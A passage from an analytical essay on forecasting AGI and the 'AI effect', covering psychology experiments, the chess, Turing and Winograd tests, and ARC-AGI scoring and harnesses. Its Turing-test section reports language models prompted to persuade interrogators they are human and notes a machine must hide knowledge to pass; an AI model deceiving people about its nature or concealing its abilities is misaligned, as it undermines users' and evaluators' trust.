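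Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would rate the shared attributes as less essential after reading about AI, but those ratings didn't fall. In an article for SPSP, a professional society of psychologists, the two confirm that only ratings of the distinctive attributes changed. This result fits poorly with the strong form of the AI effect, in which an ability stops counting once a machine has it. On that view, ratings of logic and language should have fallen in these experiments, the best known to carry the effect's name.

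People can still move the goalposts by adding requirements without devaluing the old ones. Someone who would once have accepted a machine that could converse and reason may now ask for a sense of humour as well. However, the participants were rating what is essential to being human. A person can think love is essential to being human without requiring it of AGI, so it is a guess that these ratings would lead people to define AGI in a way that is harder to meet.

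### Whether people devalue what machines can do

Other psychologists have also tested whether people devalue human attributes that AI threatens. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, started from the same theory, and found in a preliminary study that a Go champion's defeat by AI threatened people's sense of human rationality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, cite that paper among earlier work in which the threatened attributes kept their importance. Their own three experiments, with 920 Chinese participants, gave a different result.

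Xu and colleagues studied how much importance people give to "agency", the capacity to think and act, which they measured with seven abilities including planning, communication and thought. In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, and 80 read nothing. On a seven-point scale, the average importance of agency was 4.65 for those who read about capable robots, 5.01 for those who read nothing and 5.20 for those who read about limited robots. The average for those who read about capable robots was 0.46 standard deviations lower than for those who read nothing. A second experiment, with 350 people, again found lower ratings after the text about capable robots (4.85 against 5.27). The importance of "experience", which includes desires and emotions, hardly differed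 between the groups.

This looks like the strong AI effect, but the scale makes it hard to be sure. Xu and colleagues asked whether each ability was "more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale from 1 (robots) to 7 (humans). Someone who has just read that robots plan and communicate well may decide that planning matters more to robots than they had thought, and so answer closer to 1 even if they consider planning just as essential to humans as before. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and found no fall in the ratings. The averages in Xu and colleagues' study also all stayed above the midpoint of 4, so even readers who had just learned about ChatGPT's agency rated agency, on average, as more essential for humans.

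Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no fall in importance ratings because they used attributes that people had long considered machine-like, such as computation and detecting sounds, and already rated as unimportant. This may partly explain the result, but Santoro and Monin's list of shared attributes also included language, logic and communication. Xu and colleagues mention morality among the robot traits they examined, while Santoro and Monin counted it as distinctively human and saw its rating rise.

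The proposed cause is "distinctiveness threat", the feeling that the line between humans and machines is blurring. In the second experiment, participants felt this much more strongly after reading the text about capable robots, but the feeling statistically accounted for only about a fifth of the text's effect on the ratings. In the third, Xu and colleagues tried to change the feeling directly. All 330 participants read about advances in robots. Half then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency, and the other half read that it wasn't, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The two groups' ratings differed by about 0.23 standard deviations. But such texts also change what people believe about robots, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feeling threatened.

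### When machines make people seem less human

In the experiments described so far, people responded to capable machines by setting humans apart from them. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people who see a humanlike mind in a machine may instead put it in the same mental category as humans. They still credit the machine with less of a mind than a person has, so including it lowers their view of people in general, an effect psychologists call assimilation.

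In one study, 451 people watched Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dance or do parkour. Viewers in a pretest had credited the robot with more of a mind when it danced than when it did parkour. Some participants then read that the robot could sense its surroundings and make its own decisions in rescue work. Others read this and also that it had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. Everyone then rated people in general on a seven-point dehumanisation scale, where a higher score means seeing them as less human, for example as superficial or "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

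| | Robot with ordinary abilities | Robot with superhuman vision |
|---|---|---|
| After watching it dance | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| After watching it do parkour | 2.99 | 3.16 |

When the dancing robot had ordinary abilities, it made people seem less human than the parkour robot did. The result reversed when it had superhuman vision. Kim and McGill attribute the reversal to a contrast effect, in which a machine that sees X-rays is so unlike a person that people stop grouping it with humans and compare humans to it instead, which makes humans seem more human.

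Intellectual ability alone did not produce assimilation. In another study, 651 people read about one of three fictitious AI services in medicine: a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions, a diagnosis program that combined scans with records of conversations between doctors and patients, or a simple program that summarised surveys. Dehumanisation averaged 3.12 among those who read about the therapy program, 2.92 for the diagnosis program and 2.86 for the survey program. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

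The participants' ratings of the programs matter more for AGI. They rated the therapy program, which had a good bedside manner, slightly higher on capacity to think and plan (4.05) than the diagnosis program, which combined scans and records into a treatment plan (3.81), although the difference could be chance. If the public judges whether AGI has arrived in the same way, its view will depend heavily on how machines interact with people, and a socially fluent system could cause false alarms.

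In a further study, Kim and McGill had 280 people rate AI and a typical stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human). Participants who read that AI had become emotionally capable placed AI at 41 and the stranger at 78. Those who read about AI's emotional limits placed AI at 27 and the stranger at 83. The gap between human and machine was 20 points smaller in the first group. Most of that difference again came from ratings of AI, which were about 14 points higher, while ratings of the stranger were about 6 points lower.

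### Credit for success

When people learn that a machine has succeeded at something hard, they might think it more intelligent, or they might decide that the task never needed intelligence. A pilot study in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) bears on this question, though the paper is about whether people expect intelligent machines to be good. Myers and Everett told 374 people in Britain about OmegaAI, an invented system whose developers claimed it could help design vaccines. Half read that independent experts had tested it and found that within minutes it identified a promising vaccine very similar to one that had taken scientists years. The others read that its answers made almost no biological sense.

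Readers of the success story rated OmegaAI's intelligence at 5.42 out of 7, against 3.60 among readers of the failure story. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 is the intelligence of an average human, the success story raised its rating from −0.76 to 0.87. If people raised their standard as fast as machines improve (k = 1 in the model of a rising standard), the two groups should have given about the same rating, but their ratings clearly differed.

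The wording of the question probably reduced the AI effect. Myers and Everett defined intelligence as the ability to "reason, problem solve, and acquire new knowledge", which left little room for a reader to object that OmegaAI had done all this and still wasn't intelligent. Fixing a definition in a forecast works in much the same way. It would be worth rerunning the study without the definition to see whether the effect is stronger.

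People who use real chatbots also rate them generously. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), 90% of users rated the chatbot they had talked to as intelligent or somewhat intelligent, and 75% rated it as conscious. These users had evidently not adopted Tesler's rule that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. But "somewhat intelligent" is a weak endorsement, and a single round of ratings can't show whether the standard has changed.

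### When failures become rare

Standards can also move without anybody feeling threatened. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, as threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral ones as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. Warning people about the effect didn't prevent it, and neither did paying them to resist it.

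If the same effect holds for AI, people will count smaller faults as failures when large ones become uncommon. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 answers from a system and finds serious errors in 200. A year later, only 20 of a new system's 1,000 answers have serious errors, but the reviewer also marks down 80 for clumsy reasoning that would previously have passed. The recorded failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, but by the original standard it would have fallen to 2%. A definition of AGI that requires reliability "comparable" to a person's would be especially vulnerable to this shift, because the reviewer decides what counts as a lapse.

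Levari and colleagues did not study judgements of AI, so this is an analogy, and it may not carry over neatly. Users give better systems harder work, so the failures they see may not become rare. They may also have good reason to be stricter, because a mistake that is harmless in a party invitation can matter a great deal in a contract. A fair test would mix some of the old system's answers, unlabelled, with the new ones. If reviewers fail old answers that they once passed, their standard has risen.

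### From these ratings to a detection probability

A forecaster can't get a value of d from any of these experiments. The participants were members of the public, while the people who write AGI definitions and judge claims to have met them are mostly specialists. Participants also gave their ratings in the same survey as the reading, and a shift measured within minutes may not last a week. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. Monin told Simmons that the effect is probably growing as news of AI accumulates, but in the SPSP article he and Santoro also ask whether people who routinely use these tools still feel threatened by them. Their experiments don't show whether the effect has grown or weakened since the data were collected.

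An experiment to measure d would need specialists, a written criterion and a performance that meets it. The researcher would tell half the specialists that a machine produced the performance and half that a person did, then ask them all whether it satisfies the criterion. If both groups mostly reject it, they probably find the criterion unclear, while a lower acceptance rate under the machine label would be evidence of a double standard. The earlier estimate of d = 0.5 included an 80% chance that the judges apply the original standard. If only 40% of the specialists accepted the performance under the machine label, replacing the 80% with that figure would lower d to about 0.25.

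## Tests of intelligence that were set aside after machines passed them

Without running such an experiment, a forecaster can study cases where specialists committed in writing to a test that a machine later passed. Three well-documented examples are chess, the Turing test and the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language understanding. After each pass, people concluded that the test had not measured intelligence. If they had good reasons, the forecaster is better off without the test. If they were making excuses, they might make the same excuses about AGI, which would mean a low detection probability d.

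### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought any program that good would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might answer, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He called this speculation and warned readers that his opinions might change.

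In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) quotes a profile of Hofstadter that attributes the win to brute force. For each legal move, the computer considered its opponent's possible responses, then its own responses to those, and so on. Deep Blue could not discuss poetry, so it did not fit Hofstadter's description of the general program he had expected, and its win showed that he had been wrong about what chess requires.

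Hofstadter did not immediately dismiss chess as a test of intelligence. That October he organised public symposia on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity, and Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* lists chess and go among the fields in which he had found programs with strikingly human-like results. By 2013 he was distinguishing performance from thought. He complained in the profile that very few people are interested in how human intelligence works, whereas his own question was "what is thinking?" In a later interview, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he considers when a computer that says "I" could convince us that there is a genuine "I" behind the word.

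Hofstadter was answering a different question each time, so these remarks are not clearly a retreat from chess to thinking and then to selfhood. He had also written a book about selfhood, *I Am a Strange Loop*, before the interview. Deep Blue refuted only his claim about chess, and he had little choice but to give that up.

Others had never shared it. Davis, writing after Deep Blue's win, recalled that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he acknowledged that hindsight might be distorting his memory.

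### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, because he thought it absurd to settle the question by a Gallup poll on how people use the word "think". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

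Read literally, this sets the pass mark at the rate at which men fool the interrogator when they pretend to be women. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. By that figure, a machine has to fool only three interrogators in ten.

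Jones and Bergen ran what they consider the standard version of the Turing test and released their first results in 2025 (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. If interrogators pick the machine as the person half the time, they can't tell the two apart. The participants were 126 UC San Diego students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

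Some of the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus some background information. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. In a later run with 205 people from Prolific, every conversation lasted 15 minutes. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

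| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person about three times in four, more often than it needed to pass. Without a persona, it beat Turing's 30% figure among the Prolific participants and just missed it among the students. Even ELIZA came within three percentage points of that figure on Prolific, which suggests that a machine could reach it without much intelligence.

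Turing had imagined interrogators asking about chess, mathematics and poetry, but they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators tended to be right when they based their verdict on a witness not knowing something, so a machine has to hide knowledge to pass.

Jones and Bergen conclude that these systems pass the Turing test, and suggest that it measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that passing the test "forces us to rethink what it measures". Someone replying to a forum post about the first results, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, argued that people shouldn't yet say that AI had passed. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review,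 had already said that ChatGPT appeared to have passed or sidestepped the test, but might not seem human because it answered too fast and made too few spelling mistakes. Those traits help distinguish a machine from a person, but they are odd grounds for doubting its intelligence.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail the test in Finnish, because models have seen less Finnish text than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They registered this prediction beforehand, but ChatGPT 5.2 passed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person, 16 chose the machine instead and 3 were undecided. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer in 23 exchanges and were right in only two. Segersven and Henttonen now treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social group.

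Both teams had a written criterion, and both recorded the pass, though one had predicted a failure. A forecaster who defined AGI in 2010 as "passes a five-minute, three-party Turing test" would therefore have to count it as having arrived. But the teams changed what they inferred from a pass, which matters to a forecaster who used the test as a proxy for something broader.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

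In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing Turing's test with one he thought would be trivial to mark and hard to game. In each question, the test-taker must say what a pronoun refers to, and changing one word in the sentence changes the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes it mean the suitcase. The test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50% on average, as does any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun. People score around 95%.

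*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a first-hand account. Davis wrote most of the original questions, and Vid Kocijan built the first system that did much better than chance. The paper recalls early claims that a system which solved the test would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could act intelligently in roughly the sense Turing had in mind.

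For years the test looked very hard. The only formal contest, in 2016, used 60 pronoun questions of a related kind, and the best of six systems scored 58%. In May 2019 Kocijan's system answered 72.5% of a standard set of 273 questions correctly, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) calls the second score human-like and identifies the system as RoBERTa, a language model that researchers had trained further for the task.

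Kocijan and colleagues concluded that both of the original claims were false. Language models in 2022 still gave nonsensical answers to simple questions, and there was little evidence that they could consistently reason with common sense. Kocijan and colleagues also report that 37 of the test's 273 questions can be answered by word association. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker must "get it repaired", and roofs are repaired more often than trees. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score only about 57%, so this flaw explains little of the 90%.

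Elazar and others attributed the models' high scores to lax marking, subtle clues in the questions and answers picked up from training data. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. Leaked answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since another model had scored 89% in June 2019 on questions from a previously unreleased collection. Most plausibly, the models had learned enough about how words go together to resolve most of these pronouns, and Levesque and his colleagues had underestimated how well a model could do this without common sense.

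### When a pass counts against the test

The best defence of dropping these tests is that a pass by a narrow system exposes the test as a poor proxy. Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that a given system is general, and that a general system passes 90% of the time. Let q be the chance that a system which isn't general passes anyway. By Bayes' rule,

probability that a system is general, given a pass = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × q)

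This is 0.09/0.135, or 67%, if q is 5%, but only 0.09/0.81, or 11%, if q is 80%, in which case we learn almost nothing from the pass. Hofstadter's prediction about chess amounted to claiming that q was close to zero, which Deep Blue showed was wrong.

A test with a high q can still be useful while machines are failing it. At q = 80%, a failure lowers the chance that the system is general from 10% to about 5%, because a general system would probably have passed. People who take such a weak test seriously for years and then lose interest on the day a machine passes it may therefore be acting reasonably, not in bad faith.

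The argument depends on knowing that the system that passed is narrow. Suppose a forecaster thinks q, the chance that a narrow system passes the test, is equally likely to be 5% or 80%. If a system that plainly does only one thing passes, 80% becomes 16 times as likely as 5%, and the forecaster should be 94% sure that the test is poor. When the next system passes, the chance that it is general rises only to about 12%.

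If nobody knows whether the system is general, the forecaster has to revise their opinion of both the test and the system. A pass raises the chance that the test is poor from 50% to 86% and the chance that the system is general from 10% to 19%. For someone who had been 90% confident in the test, a pass would raise the chance that the system is general further, to 44%, and the chance that the test is poor from 10% to 40%. People who evade a result revise only their opinion of the test. They reason that the machine passed but obviously isn't intelligent, so the test must be bad.

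Deep Blue is the clearest example of a machine passing a test of intelligence without being generally intelligent, because it obviously did nothing but play chess. The systems that beat the Winograd test in 2019 are almost as clear an example, since researchers had tuned them to that kind of question. The models that passed the Turing test are harder to judge. They can do many things besides chat, so an observer can't just assume that they are narrow and conclude that the test is flawed. But ELIZA's 27% success rate is independent evidence that interrogators are easy to fool, and the effect of the persona shows that the result depended heavily on style.

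### Telling a justified change from an evasion

*Summits and Goalposts* applies the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes to abandoned tests of intelligence. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, also patched their theory to fit awkward observations, but their patches predicted nothing new. By analogy, critics may drop a test if they propose another that could go against them, as the designers of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests do with each new version. Critics who only explain why the last pass didn't count are patching their theory as the Ptolemaic astronomers did.

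When a critic drops a test that a machine has passed, it helps to ask whether the critic has named the next test in advance, whether anyone gave the reason for dropping the old one before the machine passed, and whether the critic would apply the same reason to people.

Early warnings are best documented for the Winograd challenge. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. That April the researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system. Critics of the Turing test have worried about gullible judges for decades. Sociologists had also been using the same game for twenty years to see whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, so Segersven and Henttonen did not invent their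 reading of the test to explain away a surprising result. The evidence is weakest for chess, where only Davis's recollection supports an early warning and Hofstadter's printed prediction counts against one.

An early warning from somebody isn't enough, though. Jones and Bergen mention a count of more than 800 claims and counterarguments about the Turing test. With that many, anyone who dislikes a result can find a respectable earlier source for almost any excuse. A warning is worth more when the person now using it is the one who gave it, or when it predicted how the machine would succeed, as Hofstadter's email did.

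We can tell good objections from bad ones, even about the same machine, by asking whether they would also count against a person. The objection that Deep Blue can't do anything except play chess passes this test, but the objection that it only calculates does not, since grandmasters keep their titles even though they calculate too. Some might say that a language model that needs a persona hasn't really passed the Turing test. Jones and Bergen point out that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instructions, so a fair version of this objection would need an experiment that gives them those instructions.

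Some researchers, one as early as 2013, wanted systems to explain their answers to Winograd questions. This is a sensible addition, but readers usually resolve the pronouns in these questions automatically, before they notice any ambiguity. Someone would have to find out how well people explain their choices before failing a machine for poor explanations.

By the same test, a requirement that nobody stated until a machine failed it can still be real if people were already holding each other to it. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a student who had made friends online and realised, when thinking about AI companions, that such friends would expect to meet if one of them travelled near the other. Nobody had written this down as part of friendship, but the student would have felt hurt if a friend had come to town without getting in touch, so the expectation existed before any AI failed to satisfy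 it.

All three cases are weaker on naming the next test. Kocijan and colleagues propose asking systems free-form questions about a long document, or having them carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They admit that such answers are harder to mark, and they give no pass mark. Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert interrogators and rewards for accuracy, but only as topics for research, and they don't think any single test of intelligence could be decisive. Kocijan and colleagues also write that the abilities of systems such as ChatGPT, "even if consistent", are not proof that an artificially intelligent agent exists. That is reasonable for any one ability, but repeating it for each new ability would lead to Tesler's definition, under which no machine can ever qualify.

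Naming a new test also achieves little unless critics accept the outcome. After machines solved the Winograd questions, another team built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems filtered to remove easy clues. Language models later reached near-human scores on it too. Kocijan and colleagues respond that WinoGrande's questions are often flawed, and they doubt that any large set of short, simple questions can test common sense. Both points may be right, but the second would have been more persuasive in 2011, before machines had passed such tests.

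### How far three anecdotes can be trusted

Writers on the AI effect choose chess, the Turing test and similar examples because they fit the pattern. Suppose machines had passed 20 tests of intelligence, and people had discarded 6 of them and gone on respecting the other 14. An essayist who described only three of the six would give readers the impression that people always discard a test once a machine passes it, when the true rate in this example is 30%. Nobody can find the actual rate by collecting more anecdotes.

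A better study would fix its list of tests before looking at what happened to them. It could use Davis's collection of 157 common-sense benchmarks, which Kocijan and colleagues mention. For each benchmark, a researcher could record what its creators claimed for it, whether a machine has since reached the human score, and what the creators said afterwards. This would show how often tests are set aside after machines pass them, although it would cover only one field, and most creators claim less for their benchmarks than Levesque did.

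The anecdotes also tend to merge different people into a single fickle critic. Hofstadter thought winning at chess would take general intelligence, but Davis says he himself did not think so. When Davis later trusted Winograd questions, Hofstadter told him not to. A reader who knew only that "experts" trusted chess in 1979 and the Winograd test in 2011, and later dismissed both, would think the goalposts had moved twice, when much of the apparent change comes from quoting different people.

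People can also forget what a test was once expected to show. Kocijan and colleagues write that checkers, chess and go were not problems that people believed to be essential to developing an intelligent agent. Yet Hofstadter had predicted that a program would need general intelligence to win at chess, and Davis, one of Kocijan's co-authors, had quoted that prediction years before. The two claims are strictly compatible, because Hofstadter's prediction doesn't imply that an intelligent program would need to be good at chess. But a reader of the later account would not guess that a prominent thinker had once expected the first unbeatable chess program to have a personality.

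When the same person changes standards, the change can look like learning. Hofstadter overrated chess as a test of intelligence in 1979, saw brute force win at it in 1997, and warned in 2011 that brute force would beat the Winograd test too. Davis and Leora Morgenstern, both early champions of the Winograd test, helped write the paper that declared it inadequate, and they said plainly that their side had been wrong. These are the clearest examples here of people revising a standard after a machine met it, and neither looks much like an attempt to protect human pride. Such examples are also the most likely to be published, because people who quietly drop a test seldom write about it.

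Some critics deny having moved the goalposts. Hofstadter could say that his question was always what thinking is, and that he was mistaken about which tests would answer it. Marcus, who helped write the Winograd paper, maintains that the meaning of AGI has been reasonably clear for a long time. Such claims are credible to the extent that the critic wrote the standard down early and in enough detail for a stranger to apply it.

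### Standards that became easier

Some of this history supports the opposite complaint, that people have declared tests passed on easier terms than their designers intended. Kocijan and colleagues object that Turing-test competitions, including the Loebner Prize, produced dubious results, and that the winners included "clearly non-intelligent agents" such as the chatbot Eugene Goostman. Levesque wanted a stricter test partly for this reason.

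The Winograd test then became easier than its designers had intended. They never meant anyone to train a system on Winograd questions. The test was for programs whose makers claimed to have solved pronouns in general, and the designers saw no point in a program built only for these questions. The 90% score came from a model that researchers had trained on a large set of similar problems. Someone who held to the original conditions could reasonably say in 2019, without raising the standard, that no program had yet passed.

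The result of a Turing test depends just as much on its format. In a simpler version, the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. Judges in one such study took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. When interrogators could compare a machine directly with a person, they caught older language models more than 90% of the time. Anyone who announced a pass based on the simpler version was using an easier test with the same name, which is why Jones and Bergen returned to Turing's three-player format.

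The statistical criterion can also make a test easier to pass. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. With 36 judges, the result is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about one third to about two thirds. Under this rule, a machine passes more easily when there are fewer judges, because a smaller study is less likely to detect a real difference. A forecaster who includes a Turing test in a definition of AGI should therefore state the number of judges, the share of answers they must get wrong, and how long they may talk.

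## Benchmark definitions and functional definitions compared

Even with those details fixed, a benchmark gives only the date on which a system passed a test, and the system may have passed without the ability the forecaster wanted to detect. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues. It also warns of the opposite error, in which test-takers look stupid because the procedure is unfamiliar or they can't perceive the questions properly. Shortcuts like the horse's raise the false-alarm probability f, and badly run tests lower the detection probability d.

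A functional definition is harder to meet by a shortcut than a benchmark definition, because a system has to do the actual work. But somebody has to decide which work counts, so the date on which the definition is met is vague. That date is also usually later than when a machine first had the ability, because nobody will use the system until it is cheap and reliable enough.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of generality is meaningless unless it specifies the tasks covered, their proportions, and the resources available. One of his measures of generality is average performance over a stated mix of tasks. Suppose a system scores 95% on office tasks and 30% on physical ones. It averages 88.5% if nine tasks in ten are office tasks, but 62.5% if only half are. With a pass mark of 80%, it would count as general only on the first mix. A benchmark fixes the mix by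 listing its questions, while a phrase such as "most economically valuable work" does not specify it.

Majumdar also claims to prove that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. If the status depends on an average score, this can happen only when the score is close to the pass mark, since moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most one percentage point.

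### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, the series of reasoning tests that François Chollet began in 2019, is the best case for studying how benchmarks age, because its designers have explained in writing why they replaced each version. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs the series. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes all three versions.

Each puzzle in version 1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. An average puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

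Language models made almost no progress for years, going from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In an announcement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. By July 2026 ARC Prize's results showed Claude Opus 5 at 97.5%, level with the two human testers.

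Version 2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several steps. An average puzzle takes a person about five minutes. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize described version 1 as the minimum needed to measure generalisation, and version 2 as a step further into what people can do and AI cannot. The publicly released o3, on a medium setting, scored only about 3%. ARC Prize reported that the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Within months the best commercial models were approaching 90%.

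By then the designers suspected that training on similar puzzles had given models a shortcut through both versions. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, check its solutions automatically, train it on the correct ones and repeat this millions of times, until the hidden puzzles are no longer really new to it. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a reasoning record from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which translated numbers into the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came from practice. The designers still credit versions 1 and 2 with detecting a real advance, the arrival of models that reason.

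Version 3, which came out on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even what counts as winning. The designers wanted to test exploring, building a model of an unfamiliar world, choosing goals and planning, none of which a static puzzle demands to the same extent. The score depends on how many actions the machine needs compared with people:

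score for a level = (human actions / machine actions)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops one very fast level from making up for several poor ones. A machine can therefore score low because it finishes games with too many actions or because it never finishes them.

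ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI systems. The human score means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. A machine that scores 100% has therefore done considerably better than most of the people who took the test.

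ARC Prize also made the scoring slightly more lenient in April. It changed the human baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median of those who completed the level. ARC Prize estimated that this and a higher cap raised scores by about half a percentage point, which is about as much as the best launch score in the revised paper, 0.50% from Claude Opus 4.6.

*ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a note by the blogger ddxgz, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 that spring. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16%.

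### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two headline scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores are for the same model on the same 55 hidden games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. Memory affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter, 34 points above its best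 result on the Standard harness.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who could remember what they had just tried. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had printed this comparison too.

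Suppose a forecaster wrote in March that AGI would have arrived when a system scored 90% on version 3. Has AGI arrived? ARC Prize said in the technical paper that the official leaderboard would use no harness, because a future AGI would not need outside help designed for the task. It had good evidence for this rule. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, so the strategy built into the harness did not carry over.

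OpenAI's memory features are different, since they serve all sorts of tasks. Gregory Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, had said in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that ARC Prize would accept whatever a company built into its public service, provided the company wasn't targeting the test. By that rule, the 99.9% seems acceptable. But ARC Prize also wrote in September that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, which Astra has not done.

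According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and every Astra run cost more than $17,000. A benchmark-based definition therefore has to specify the harness and the budget as well as the pass mark. Otherwise, a forecaster may be unable to tell whether a system has met the definition, even if the test is scored automatically.

### What ARC Prize had said a pass would mean

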